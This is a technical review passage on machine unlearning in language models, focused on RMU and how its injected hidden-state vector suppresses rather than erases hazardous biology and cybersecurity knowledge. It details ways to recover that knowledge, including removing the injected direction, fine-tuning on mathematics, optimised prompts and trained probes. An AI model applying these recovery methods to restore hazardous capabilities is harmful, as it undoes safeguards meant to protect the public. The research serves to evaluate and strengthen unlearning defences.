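An early version of the WMDP paper fits this reasoning. It described Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), a forerunner of RMU that computed the difference between a model's hidden states for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic. For each batch, training picked one of these difference vectors at random and added $c$ times that vector to the original hidden state to form the target. Li and colleagues reported that CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% and its MMLU accuracy only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The target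 changed from batch to batch, but if the difference vectors share a direction, their average remains long and gives training a consistent target. The final version replaced the difference vectors with a random vector.

In most of the tests Dang and colleagues report in *Beyond forgetting*, the meaning of the fixed direction made little difference to forgetting. They replaced the random vector with vectors for concepts such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, taken from classifiers trained on the model's hidden states. For Mistral-7B, WMDP accuracy fell from 55.7% to 25.5% with a random vector and to 25.0% with the truthfulness vector. MMLU accuracy fell to 53.6% and 53.0%, respectively.

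The choice of direction did affect the model's other behavior. A vector for the task of naming a country's capital raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy on that task from 24.6% to 69.0% when the prompt gave no instructions. A refusal vector made Llama-3-8B refuse all the harmless instructions in a test set, compared with 3.8% before unlearning. Those instructions were not in the forget set, so the retain term, which was computed only on Wikitext, had not confined the injection to hazardous text. Random vectors can also affect behavior outside the forget set. After one run with a random vector, Mistral-7B answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of positive test sentences in a sentiment task.

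Adding a concept vector to the hidden states at inference, without any training, did not produce selective forgetting. As the vector's length increased, WMDP and MMLU accuracy either both stayed the same or both fell. RMU's selectivity must therefore come from the trained weights, which add the long vector on some texts and not on others.

A related method in *Beyond forgetting* sets the target by subtracting $c$ times the hidden state's component along a concept vector from the hidden state. With the truthfulness vector, this lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy to 32.9% and its MMLU accuracy to 52.0%. With $c = 1$, the target would be slightly shorter than the original hidden state, so this would be an example of forgetting without norm growth. A large $c$ reverses the component instead of just removing it, and the target can then be longer than the original.

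Qwen2.5-7B is the clearest exception to the rule that any fixed direction works. A random vector lowered its WMDP accuracy only from 64.4% to 58.8%. A vector associated with step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 42.6%, and one associated with seeing five worked examples lowered it to 41.6%. These two vectors also reduced MMLU accuracy more, from 71.8% to 62.8% and 58.7% respectively, compared with 69.0% for the random vector. Perhaps Qwen's later layers tolerate random directions better than those of Zephyr or Mistral. The random vector may also have been too short relative to Qwen's hidden states, in which case a larger $c$ would make it work.

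## What an RMU model still knows beneath the injected activation

RMU adds a long vector to the hidden states on hazardous text, which can mask those states without erasing them. The informal research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, 2024) examines what remains, based on a few days of experiments. It compares Zephyr-7B with the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released, which had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

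### Similarity and norm, layer by layer

The RMU model stopped producing sentences on hazardous questions. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral drug, the original model gave one, while the RMU model output "The" followed by a long run of line breaks. The RMU model responded to a question about Thumb mode, a compact instruction format for ARM processors, with a jumble of unconnected words.

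Arditi and Chughtai ran a handful of such prompts through both models and compared the hidden states at the last token. From the start of layer 8 onwards, the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states was much lower, and the norm of the RMU model's hidden states rose clearly at that point. The input to layer 8 is the output of layer 7, where RMU applied its loss during training. They concluded that the model injects a large vector just before layer 8 when the text is hazardous and otherwise does almost nothing.

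Neither curve alone shows whether the original hidden state survives, but their product gives a partial answer. This is a derivation, not part of the note. Write $h$ for the original model's hidden state and $h'$ for the RMU model's. Then

$$\cos(h', h)\,\frac{\lVert h' \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \frac{h' \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

The right-hand side is the share of $h$ that $h'$ still contains. If $h'$ is three times as long as $h$ and the cosine is 0.33, the share is about 1, as it would be if training had only added a perpendicular vector. If $h'$ is still three times as long but the cosine is 0.11, the share is about a third.

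### Removing the injected direction

Comparing the RMU model with the original also gives an estimate of the injected direction. Arditi and Chughtai estimated one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, then removed the components along both from the RMU model's activations. The hidden states became more like the original model's, and the model mostly wrote coherent text again.

The coherent answers were not always correct. The answer about Thumb mode became a sensible description of a compressed instruction encoding, but the answer about influenza fluently and falsely stated that no such mutation is known. Accuracy on WMDP was used to measure how much knowledge had come back. Removing the directions closed about 71% of the accuracy gap between the RMU model and the original on biology, and about 45% on cybersecurity.

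In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) scored the same released model and found that RMU had lowered biology accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9% and cybersecurity accuracy from 42.6% to 27.7%. On those figures, the recovery was about 24 of the 34.5 points lost on biology and about 7 of the 15 lost on cybersecurity.

### The gap that remained

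Arditi and Chughtai divide RMU's effect into two parts. The shallow part comes from the large vector, and removing the vector undoes it. The deeper part is the loss of accuracy that remains, which they take as a sign that the model can no longer access some of its knowledge even without the vector. They measured this part only as a remainder, so it also includes anything their test failed to undo.

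RMU may repurpose MLP neurons to write the injected vector, which would explain why some knowledge stays lost after the vector is removed. If such a neuron used to add useful information about virology, removing the vector would not restore that information. Preliminary checks were inconclusive, so this remains a hypothesis.

RMU's loss gives the hypothesis some support, by a short calculation that is not a published result. Take a neuron with activation $a$ in the last trained block. On forget text, a plain gradient step changes its output weights in proportion to

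$$a\,(c\,u - h)$$

where $h$ is the current hidden state. The first term adds the injected vector and the second subtracts the hidden state itself. If $h$ has length 3 and $c$ is 6.5, the second term starts out at almost half the size of the first. Averaging over many tokens weakens it, because only what their hidden states have in common accumulates. Removing the component along $u$ leaves this subtraction in the weights. RMU can therefore do some real damage, which would fall more on what hazardous texts share than on the facts that distinguish them.

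The damage in Zephyr-7B seems small, however. When Łucki and colleagues let the removed component differ from layer to layer, they measured 64.7% on biology and 41.6% on cybersecurity, almost exactly the original model's scores. Much of the apparent deeper damage therefore probably came from using one direction for the whole network. Later blocks respond to an unfamiliar input with unfamiliar updates, which a single direction does not capture. Deeb and Roger also ran their retraining test on this released model and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

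### How much a multiple-choice score reveals

Every recovery figure so far is a change in accuracy on four-option questions, which a model can answer correctly without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

Some of the 71% recovery may reflect test-taking habits rather than knowledge of biology. An RMU model that produces gibberish has lost both, and removing the vector restores both. A model that knew no biology but always picked the longest option would score 46%, which would appear to close 47% of the gap in Zephyr-7B, or about 16 of the 24 points that Arditi and Chughtai recovered. Real models do not follow this rule so strictly, so the true share is probably lower, but how much lower cannot be determined from the score. Accuracy near the original model's 64% is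 harder to explain this way.

O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar in models that had never learned the material well. They trained the models from scratch after filtering text about dangerous biology out of the data. Adversarial changes to these models' hidden states were surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice accuracy, but did not work when the model had to score each answer without seeing the other options. The researchers suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

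They also built two stricter versions of the test. One drops the questions that three other language models could guess from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other keeps 1,076 questions and has the model score each answer separately. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) counts only the questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This excludes questions the model gets right only because it favors a particular letter, but a model that always chose the longest option would still pass on questions where that option is correct.

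Cybersecurity scores have the same weakness. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines which questions an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B got right more often after an attack. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions that improved and in 14% of the seven others, though this is only weak evidence because there are so few questions. One of the two questions that improved most asks what the "max_len" flag of a software-testing tool does. The correct answer, that it sets a maximum length, can be guessed from the flag's name.

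### A replication on Gemma-2-2B

*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026) reports a later experiment, from an undergraduate thesis, that repeated the test on a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and added a control. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 34.9 | 49.7 |
| After RMU | 25.6 | 26.8 | 43.4 |
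| After RMU, injected direction removed | 50.6 | 32.2 | 47.3 |
| After RMU, random direction removed | 25.2 | 26.7 | 43.7 |

The reported recovery is 74.2% of the gap on biology and 65.8% on cybersecurity, while the accuracies in the table give about 75% and 66%. The cybersecurity figure is a share of a gap of only 8 points. RMU also lowered this model's MMLU score by more than 6 points, and removing the direction restored 4 of them, so the injection had affected ordinary questions too.

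The random control rules out the possibility that removing any direction at all would help, but it is a weak control. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions holds almost none of the hidden state, so removing it should change very little.

duahaulaplanh found that the directions for biology and cybersecurity had a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers, and concluded that the model uses one shared mechanism for both topics. Some of this similarity may come from RMU's target vectors, because two independent draws already have a cosine of about 0.75.

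The more ambitious claim is that the model builds the injected direction from its own features for the topic. To test this, duahaulaplanh used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many components that people can often label, and identified which components at layer 5 would most increase the hidden state's alignment with the injected direction a few layers later. In the original model these were general components, such as "C++ memory management" and statistical terms, while in the RMU model they included components for words about infectious diseases and medical imaging.

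This is good evidence about what triggers the injection, but weaker evidence about what the injected vector consists of, because a component can activate a neuron without appearing in the vector the neuron writes. As evidence about triggers, it agrees with Arditi and Chughtai's hypothesis that neurons already responsive to the topic now write the injected vector.

According to duahaulaplanh, the remaining quarter to a third of the gap comes from a real, diffuse change to the weights. The main evidence is that two components related to infections and medicine stayed active after the removal. Removing the stronger one raised biology accuracy by only 1.1 points and cybersecurity accuracy by 1.6, which is odd for a medical component. Such a remainder can also disappear under a better test, as it did in the finer test on Zephyr-7B.

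One person did this work on one small model. The choice of direction relied on a classifier trained on another language model's judgements of which outputs were incoherent. About four-fifths of the training examples were labelled incoherent, which the author attributes to the small base model often failing to answer at all. The replication therefore adds support for the claim that removing one direction restores most of the lost accuracy, but much less for any account of how the model produces that direction.

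### Six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B

The two experiments above each tested a single RMU model. An informal comparison from a short AI safety research sprint ran similar tests on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. Two of the six versions used RMU or a variant of it. The versions with "ILU" in their names add a training term meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. IDK-AP trains the model to say it doesn't know, while preserving its other answers.

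The third column shows biology accuracy after removing a direction estimated by comparing each model with the original. The fourth shows biology accuracy after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, and the last shows MMLU accuracy before and after that fine-tuning.

| Method | After unlearning | Direction removed | After mathematics training | MMLU, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28 | 53.9 | 69.5 | 62.5 / 59.2 |
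| ILU-RMU | 34 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 65.3 / 59.4 |
| NPO | 27 | 56.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 / 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 47.3 / 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26 | no confirmed rise | 54.1 | 24.9 / 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27 | no confirmed rise | 44.3 | 54.7 / 57.1 |

Removing the direction from the RMU model closed 57% of the gap, while training it on mathematics problems closed 92%. Mathematics problems cannot teach virology, so nearly all of the biology that the benchmark measures must still have been in the weights. Removing the direction therefore underestimated how much knowledge the model had kept.

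Removing a direction also closed 64% of the gap for NPO, which has no target vector, so this kind of recovery is not specific to methods that deliberately inject one. The comparison did not include norm measurements. The NPO model also produced incoherent text whatever the prompt, so it still could not answer a question in words despite its higher score.

The GradDiff result has a different problem because that model began at chance on MMLU and regained 30 points after mathematics training, so its biology gain came with a general recovery. The biology was probably still stored, but the model had also lost access to nearly everything else.

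Refusal could also have hidden the knowledge. Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Only the ILU-RMU model had a clean direction of this kind. Removing it lowered refusals on a set of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but biology accuracy did not rise, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 points. Something other than refusal therefore suppressed the biology knowledge in that model.

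The comparison also examined the explanations the models generated for questions whose answers had changed to the correct option. The explanation supported the answer in 40% of these cases for the RMU model and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the other cases it contradicted the answer, made no sense or was irrelevant. For questions the models had answered correctly all along, the explanation supported the answer in 63% and 60% of cases, respectively, so part of the problem was a general loss of coherence. The samples were small, but they suggest that benchmark accuracy overstates how much usable knowledge returned.

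### A test without answer options

Testing facts with one-word answers avoids the problem of guessable options. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught the small model Qwen3-0.6B the birth cities of invented people, then used RMU to make it forget the cities for 48 of them. The comparison model had the same training without those 48 people.

Two tests of what the RMU model still knows gave conflicting results. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a hidden state, found the right city 10% of the time, the same as in the model that had never learned it. But when Kaleem retrained the RMU model on half of the forgotten people, its accuracy on the other half rose much more than the never-taught model's did. This gain scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. The middle layers also kept a partial trace of the right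 city.

At the layers where the linear probes failed, this RMU model had lost more than a fixed vector would hide, because a probe can learn to subtract a vector that is added to every hidden state. Łucki and colleagues found a similar pattern in Zephyr-7B. Reading answers directly from its hidden states gave close to chance accuracy at every layer, even though the knowledge was recoverable. One possible explanation for both results is that the injection stops later blocks from retrieving the fact, so the fact never appears in the hidden state, although the weights that would supply it are unchanged.

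Kaleem's RMU model also gave the correct city a probability about 2,400 times lower than the never-taught model did, which ignorance would not produce. Unlike Li and colleagues' recipe, however, Kaleem's setup applied the steering only to the last token of the prompt and the answer. The model also barely met Kaleem's limit on general damage, and RMU failed altogether on GPT-2 Small.

### Suppression, and the part that length plays

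RMU's design makes it likely to suppress knowledge rather than erase it. In Zephyr-7B, it trains the MLP output weights in only 3 of the model's 32 blocks. Any biology knowledge stored in the other 29 blocks remains, and RMU can only keep the model from using it.

Feng, Xu and colleagues point out in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning put substantial new information into the model, so they cannot show that the original knowledge survived. This objection applies less to removing a direction or training on mathematics, because neither supplies facts about biology, although both can restore general skills that help with multiple-choice questions.

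Suppression can still protect a model from people who can only send it prompts. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, which covers eight methods and three model families, RMU was among the methods that held up well against simple changes of prompt. However, Łucki and colleagues found that optimised prompts recovered a good part of the lost accuracy. Anyone who has the weights can recover the suppressed knowledge much more easily.

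One of WMDP's developers, commenting on *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, asked whether RMU should still count as an unlearning method and suggested calling it "circuit breaking". Arditi replied that refusal works like a classifier in front of an intact capability, so anyone who fools the classifier gets the capability back, whereas unlearning and circuit breaking aim to interfere with the capability itself. RMU seems to combine the two approaches. Neurons that respond to hazardous text act as the classifier, and the vector they write disrupts all later computation.

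These experiments do not settle whether the vector's length causes the disruption. A long vector shrinks the rest of the hidden state at the next normalisation layer, and it also gives later blocks an unusual input to process. Removing the vector ends both effects, so the recovered accuracy cannot show how much each contributed. The rise in norm at layer 8 fits either explanation. Separating them would require varying the vector's length while keeping its direction fixed, without retraining the model.

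## How to measure norm-based suppression in an unlearned model

To test whether a change in the size of a model's internal vectors is hiding the forget text, an evaluator runs the same text through the original and unlearned models and compares their vectors. The measurements below follow from the earlier definitions and derivations and are not a published standard. All numbers in the examples are invented.

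The evaluator should run both models on the same fixed text, not on text they generate. If the unlearned model generates gibberish, its hidden states could differ from the original model's only because the words differ. A fixed text lets the evaluator compare the two models token by token. The evaluator records the hidden states after every block, before normalisation, along with the logits, for forget text, retain text and some ordinary text that was not used in the unlearning.

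Two extra models are useful as controls. The first never trained on the forget set. The second is a copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on retain text for as many steps as the unlearning run, which shows how much norms drift from fine-tuning itself.

### Length and direction of the hidden state

Write $h$ for a token's hidden state in the original model and $h'$ for the same token's hidden state in the unlearned model. The basic measurements are the norm ratio and the cosine similarity:

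$$r = \frac{\lVert h' \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad k = \cos(h', h)$$

The product $rk$ is the share of $h$ that $h'$ still contains, as derived earlier. In an RMSNorm model, normalisation gives both hidden states the same length, so the cosine $k$ is the strength at which the next block receives the original signal.

| Norm ratio $r$ | Cosine $k$ | Share $rk$ | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
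| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Almost nothing has changed at this layer |
| 3.0 | 0.99 | 2.97 | The whole hidden state has grown, so later updates count for about a third as much |
| 3.2 | 0.31 | 0.99 | A long vector sits on top of an intact hidden state |
| 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.32 | A long vector has arrived and two-thirds of the original state has gone |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | The direction has changed without any growth |

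The norm ratio alone cannot distinguish the three middle rows, and the cosine alone cannot distinguish the third row from the last, so the evaluator should plot both by layer. In an RMU model, the ratio should stay near 1 up to the target layer and then jump, as it did in the released Zephyr-7B model. After gradient ascent, growth is more likely to build up in the deeper layers. A ratio of 3.2 on forget text and 1.05 on retain text would mean the growth is selective, while a ratio of 3 on both would mean the retain term had not confined it to forget text.

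The share $rk$ can still fail to reveal the loss of a single fact, because much of a hidden state is common to all texts. Suppose the common part has length 10 and the part that encodes "1948" is perpendicular to it and has length 1. If training deletes the second part, the cosine between the old and new hidden states is still 0.995.

A better test uses pairs of prompts. In each model, the evaluator subtracts the hidden state for a question about another organisation from the hidden state for the question about the World Health Organization, then compares the two models' difference vectors. The subtraction removes whatever the two hidden states have in common, including an injected vector if it is equally long in both.

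### First tokens and misleading averages

In many transformers, the first token of a text has a hidden state with a much larger norm than any other token's. Unlearning may barely change this norm, because the first token can only attend to itself. Suppose it is 1,000 in both the original and unlearned models, while the norms of the other tokens rise from 20 to 60, a ratio of 3. For a question of 10 tokens, the average norm rises only from 118 to 154, a ratio of 1.31. For a passage of 100 tokens, the ratio of the averages is 2.33, so the same model's norms would seem to have grown by different amounts on short and long texts.

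Dropping the first token and computing the ratio separately for every remaining position avoids this. The median and the 90th percentile are both worth reporting, because if only the hazardous words in a passage trigger an injection, the median could stay at 1 while a tenth of the tokens have a ratio of 5.

### Logits with their mean subtracted

Since only the differences between logits matter, the raw size of a logit vector means little. Logits of 3, 2 and 0 have a norm of 3.6, and logits of 103, 102 and 100, which give the same probabilities, have a norm of 176. Subtracting the mean removes any such shared constant:

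$$\tilde z_v = z_v - \frac{1}{V}\sum_u z_u$$

After subtracting the mean, both vectors become 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, with a norm of 2.16. Doubling the original logits doubles this norm to 4.32. If the mean-subtracted norm is much larger in the unlearned model than in the original, the differences between logits have grown.

One irrelevant token's logit can grow enough to suppress the forget token while the logit norm barely changes. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and its mean-subtracted logits have a typical size of 2, so their norm is about 716. If unlearning raises one irrelevant token's logit from the average to 50 above it, the forget token's probability falls to nearly zero, but the norm rises by only 0.24%. The evaluator therefore also needs to measure the logit gap and the entropy of the prediction.

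### The best single scaling factor

Dividing by the right number undoes a pure rescaling of the logits. To see how much of the change was rescaling, the evaluator looks for the factor $s$ that brings $s\,\tilde z'$ nearest to $\tilde z$, where $\tilde z'$ are the unlearned model's mean-subtracted logits. Ordinary least squares gives

$$s = \frac{\tilde z' \cdot \tilde z}{\lVert \tilde z' \rVert^2}$$

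and the factor accounts for a share $\cos^2(\tilde z', \tilde z)$ of the squared length of the original logits. Here are three ways to unlearn a token whose logit was 3, against rivals at 2 and 0. Its probability was 0.71.

| Logits after unlearning | Forget token's probability | Best factor | Share accounted for | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.5, 0 | 0.44 | 4 | 100% | 0.71 |
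| 48, 52, 0 | 0.018 | 0.049 | 85% | 0.43 |
| −1.9, 2, 0 | 0.018 | None above zero | None | No restoration |

The bottom two rows have the same forget loss, so you can't distinguish them by forget loss alone. The middle row is the earlier example, where a small change in ranking was followed by a large increase in scale. In the last row, training lowered only the forget token's logit.

A rise in probability after rescaling is weak evidence by itself, because shrinking any set of logits towards zero moves every probability towards $1/V$. This raises the probability of a strongly suppressed token even if the model retains no knowledge of it. The share of the suppression that norm inflation accounts for is a safer measure.

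Least squares also gives all 128,256 vocabulary tokens equal weight, although only a few matter to the prediction, so it is worth refitting the factor by minimising the KL divergence between the rescaled predictions and the original ones. On retain text, either fit should give a factor near 1. On forget text, a factor that is the same at every position would suggest enlarged output weights, while one that varies would suggest a mechanism that adjusts scale at each position, as GPT-2's entropy neurons do.

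### Dilution or an unfamiliar input

The recovery experiments on RMU did not establish whether the injected vector causes damage by diluting the original signal or by giving the later blocks an unfamiliar input. Two interventions at the layers after the injection would separate these effects. They use the idea of holding the normalisation scale fixed, which comes from the experiments on entropy neurons.

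- Remove the injected component but make the normalisation layers divide by the inflated length. The later blocks then receive a clean but weak signal, so any remaining loss of accuracy comes from dilution.
- Keep the injected component but make the normalisation layers divide by the original model's length. The original signal then has its full strength, so any remaining loss comes from the unfamiliar vector.

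If the first intervention left biology accuracy at 30% and the second restored it to 60%, length would account for most of the suppression. The opposite result would mean that direction matters more. The two effects may also interact, in which case neither intervention alone would restore much accuracy.

### Traces of RMU and NPO on ordinary questions

None of the cross-method studies below reports hidden-state norm ratios or mean-subtracted logit norms across the standard unlearning methods. The closest measurements are the first-token logits that Gu and colleagues recorded and the logit spread that Garg and colleagues plotted for one model. Norm growth could explain some of the other quantities these studies measure.

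In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could tell that a model had undergone unlearning. They used RMU and NPO to unlearn WMDP's topics in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish each unlearned model from its original, using either the text of a model's answers or its final hidden states while it generated them.

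Using hidden states, the classifier identified RMU models with 98.5% to 99.9% accuracy on prompts, half of which were unrelated to the forget set. The text classifier was less reliable on MMLU questions, scoring 96% for the RMU version of Yi-34B but only 54%, close to chance, for the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. For the NPO version of Zephyr-7B, it scored at least 99% on every prompt set, because NPO had also degraded the answers to unrelated questions.

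The final hidden states in this test had already passed through RMSNorm, which removes differences in length, so the classifier must have detected a difference in direction. To find its source, Chen and colleagues had each model write 100-token answers to 3,000 MMLU questions and projected its activations onto their main direction of variation. NPO strongly shifted the final normalised states of Llama-3.1-8B, so it changes more than the length of activations on ordinary questions.

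RMU produced no such shift in the final states. It did shift the MLP outputs at layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and at layers 13 to 15 in Yi-34B. These are among the layers that RMU trains. MLP outputs have not been through a normalisation layer, so growth in their norm could explain the shift. A small part of the injected vector appearing in the activations on ordinary text would produce it. But each model wrote its own answers, so part of any shift may come from differences in wording.

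Chen and colleagues also found that unlearning changed the entropy of the predictions on forget prompts and the probability of the top few tokens. NPO models had low entropy and a high maximum probability, which agrees with the very large logits that Gu and colleagues saw after NPO. Larger logit differences overall would explain the low entropy and high maximum probability, but a single token with a very large logit would explain them equally well. Either the mean-subtracted logits or the fitted scaling factor would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

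### Unlearning depth by patching

The unlearning depth score, a patching measure from Lee and colleagues, applies a procedure at each layer using the original model, the unlearned model and a model that never trained on the forget set.

1. Run the original model on a forget question and record the log-probability of the answer.
2. Copy in the hidden states of the never-trained model at the positions that predict the answer, and record how far the log-probability drops. Call this drop $D_1$. Skip the layer if the drop is 0.05 or less.
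3. Do the same with the hidden states of the unlearned model, and call the drop $D_2$.
4. Compute $D_2/D_1$ and limit it to the range from 0 to 1.

The score is the average of these ratios, weighted by $D_1$. It is 0 if the fact is intact and 1 if the unlearned model's hidden states are no more useful for recovering the fact than those of a model that never learned it. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that were trained on only half of the forget set scored 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46, which supports this scale.

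Lee and colleagues scored 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, made with eight methods at various settings. For each method, the table shows the version that did best on their other criteria, which combine forgetting, privacy and general ability. IdkNLL and IdkDPO train the model to answer "I don't know", AltPO trains it to prefer invented alternative answers, and UNDIAL trains it on the original model's predictions with the correct token's logit lowered.

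| Method | Depth score |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.87 |
| AltPO | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| IdkDPO | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | 0.52 |
| IdkNLL | 0.25 |

A cutoff score of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the forget set from those that had not, so by this standard only UNDIAL and AltPO had erased the facts. But scores depend heavily on settings. Increasing NPO's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 raised its score by 0.20, to about 0.82.

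Lee and colleagues do not measure norms, but norms could affect their score. Suppose the unlearned model's hidden state contains the fact at full strength, plus a long added vector. When that hidden state is copied into the original model, the original model's normalisation layers shrink the fact just as the unlearned model's would. The answer's log-probability drops, and the score rises as if the fact had been removed. The size of the drop might reveal this. If the never-trained model's state lowered the log-probability by 1.3 and the inflated state lowered it by 8, the ratio would be 6.2, far higher than a model that had never learned the fact would produce, but the limit in step 4 would reduce it to 1.

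Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on the ratio makes excessive unlearning look the same as perfect unlearning. A higher depth score after a more aggressive run of NPO may therefore mean deeper erasure or only a more distorted hidden state. They advise checking general ability alongside the score. Reporting the ratio without the limit would be a more direct check, as would copying the hidden state in twice, once with its component along the injected direction and once without it.

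Lee and colleagues also show that a simpler measure, the logit lens, can make a distorted hidden state look erased. The logit lens multiplies a middle layer's hidden state directly by the unembedding matrix to see which token gets the highest logit. In one IdkDPO model, the answer "historical fiction" had an erasure score of 0.80 under the logit lens, with full erasure in layers 7 to 13. Under patching, the score was 0.21, and no layer exceeded 0.25. Lee and colleagues conclude that the unlearned model stored the answer in a changed form that the original model's later layers could still use but that multiplying by the unembedding matrix could not reveal. A change in the hidden state's length or direction could contribute to this kind of error.

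### Fragmentation of difference vectors

The directions of a model's hidden states might also show whether it knows a subject. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) anonymise a question, for instance by replacing a character's name, and subtract its hidden state from that of the original question. They expect these difference vectors to point the same way when the model knows the subject and to scatter when it does not.

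Their main measure splits the questions into ten batches and averages the difference vectors in each. It then rescales each average to length 1 and takes the mean squared distance between the ten directions. The result is 0 if the directions are identical and 2 if they are all at right angles. Across ten chat models, the directions were much more scattered for invented TOFU authors than for Harry Potter, by an average of 1.2 on this scale.

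Peleg and colleagues then unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare from three models using gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and two other methods. Including the untouched models, this gave 54 conditions. Some runs were incomplete, and the main correlations used 44 or 45 runs. They attacked each unlearned model in four ways and tested whether the geometry predicted how much the attack recovered. They also compared their measures with earlier ones, such as CKA, that compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. The table gives the rank correlation for the best measure of each kind, with an asterisk if it remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

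| Attack | Best fragmentation measure | Best earlier measure |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | −0.57* | +0.38* |
| Steering the activations | −0.45* | +0.43* |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | −0.32 | +0.37* |
| Membership inference | +0.09 | +0.34 |

Fragmentation can be measured without the model from before unlearning, but it was clearly ahead only for the attack that puts examples in the prompt. That attack's average gain was near zero for every method and model, so the correlation is based on small differences. The runs also come from only three models, and on Llama-3-8B the optimised suffix failed against every method. Part of each correlation may therefore reflect differences between models rather than degrees of forgetting.

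The main fragmentation measure rescales every average direction to length 1, so it does not measure norm. After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's answers had no overlap with the correct ones, yet its fragmentation was almost the same as before unlearning. Suppression would produce this combination of intact geometry and failed output, whether it worked by changing norms or in some other way.

Another of their measures, an entropy, does depend on length because it uses the difference vectors without rescaling them. The entropy is low when the vectors lie mostly along a few directions. Ten perpendicular vectors of equal length have an entropy of 3.32 bits. If one of them becomes ten times longer, the entropy falls to 0.25 bits, even though no vector has changed direction. By this calculation, a longer difference vector on a single question could be mistaken for knowledge of the whole subject.

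RMU could make even the length-free measure misleading. If the injected vector appears on questions about Harry Potter but not on their anonymised versions, every difference vector will point along it. The directions would then agree almost perfectly, which would look like a sign of knowledge even though the agreement comes from the mechanism that hides it. Peleg and colleagues report that RMU changed fragmentation more noticeably than output-based methods did but did not eliminate the coherent geometry. Either surviving knowledge or a shared injected direction could explain this result.

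The hidden states in this study are averages over all tokens of a question, so the first token is a problem again. Suppose the first token has norm 1,000 and is included in the average. It contributes 50 in a question of 20 tokens and about 45 in an anonymised version of 22 tokens. The difference vector then has a component of norm about 5 that comes only from the number of tokens. Anonymised questions with the same number of tokens would avoid this.

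### Hidden-state leakage

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trains a new output matrix on the hidden states of each layer and uses it to generate answers. These probes start from the unlearned model's unembedding matrix, and are trained on 80% of the forget questions and tested on the remaining 20%. On TOFU, MUSE's news articles and WMDP's biology questions, they usually recovered more than the unlearned models produced themselves. For example, when asked in what year a television presenter had hosted a stag party, a question from the news set, the model answered 2004 after NPO, while a probe on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

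RMU suppressed biology knowledge less effectively on this test than on multiple choice. Its version of Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on the multiple-choice biology questions, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, yet probes that wrote free text recovered more from it than from the other two. A trained matrix can learn to ignore a fixed added vector and amplify a weak signal, so a long vector added over surviving information would produce this result, but the study did not measure norms to confirm it.

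Some of the leakage a probe measures may come from what it learned from its training questions. Each TOFU author has 20 questions, so a random split puts the same authors in both the training and test sets. The probe could learn an author's nationality or genre from one question and use it in another. Running the same probe on a model that was never trained on those authors would show how much of the leakage comes from the probe.

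Reisizadeh and colleagues also offer a theorem about why outputs and hidden states can disagree. Let $W$ be the unembedding matrix, and suppose that moving the final hidden state along some direction $v$ adds nearly the same amount to every logit. They measure the departure from this by

$$\Delta(v) = \min_{\lambda} \max_{i}\, \lvert (Wv)_i - \lambda \rvert$$

If $\Delta(v)$ is zero, softmax cancels the change, and information stored along $v$ does not appear in the output. By the theorem, the information visible in the output is at most $\Delta(v)^2$ times the variance of the signal along $v$, while the information in the hidden state stays above a bound that does not depend on $W$.

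The theorem assumes that the rest of the hidden state's variation along $v$ is random noise, independent of the prompt. This cannot hold for an ordinary language model, which computes its hidden state from the prompt without adding noise. The cancellation doesn't need this assumption because it is simple algebra, but it applies to the hidden state after the final normalisation. Before that step, a long component along $v$ does affect the output, because normalisation then shrinks everything else.

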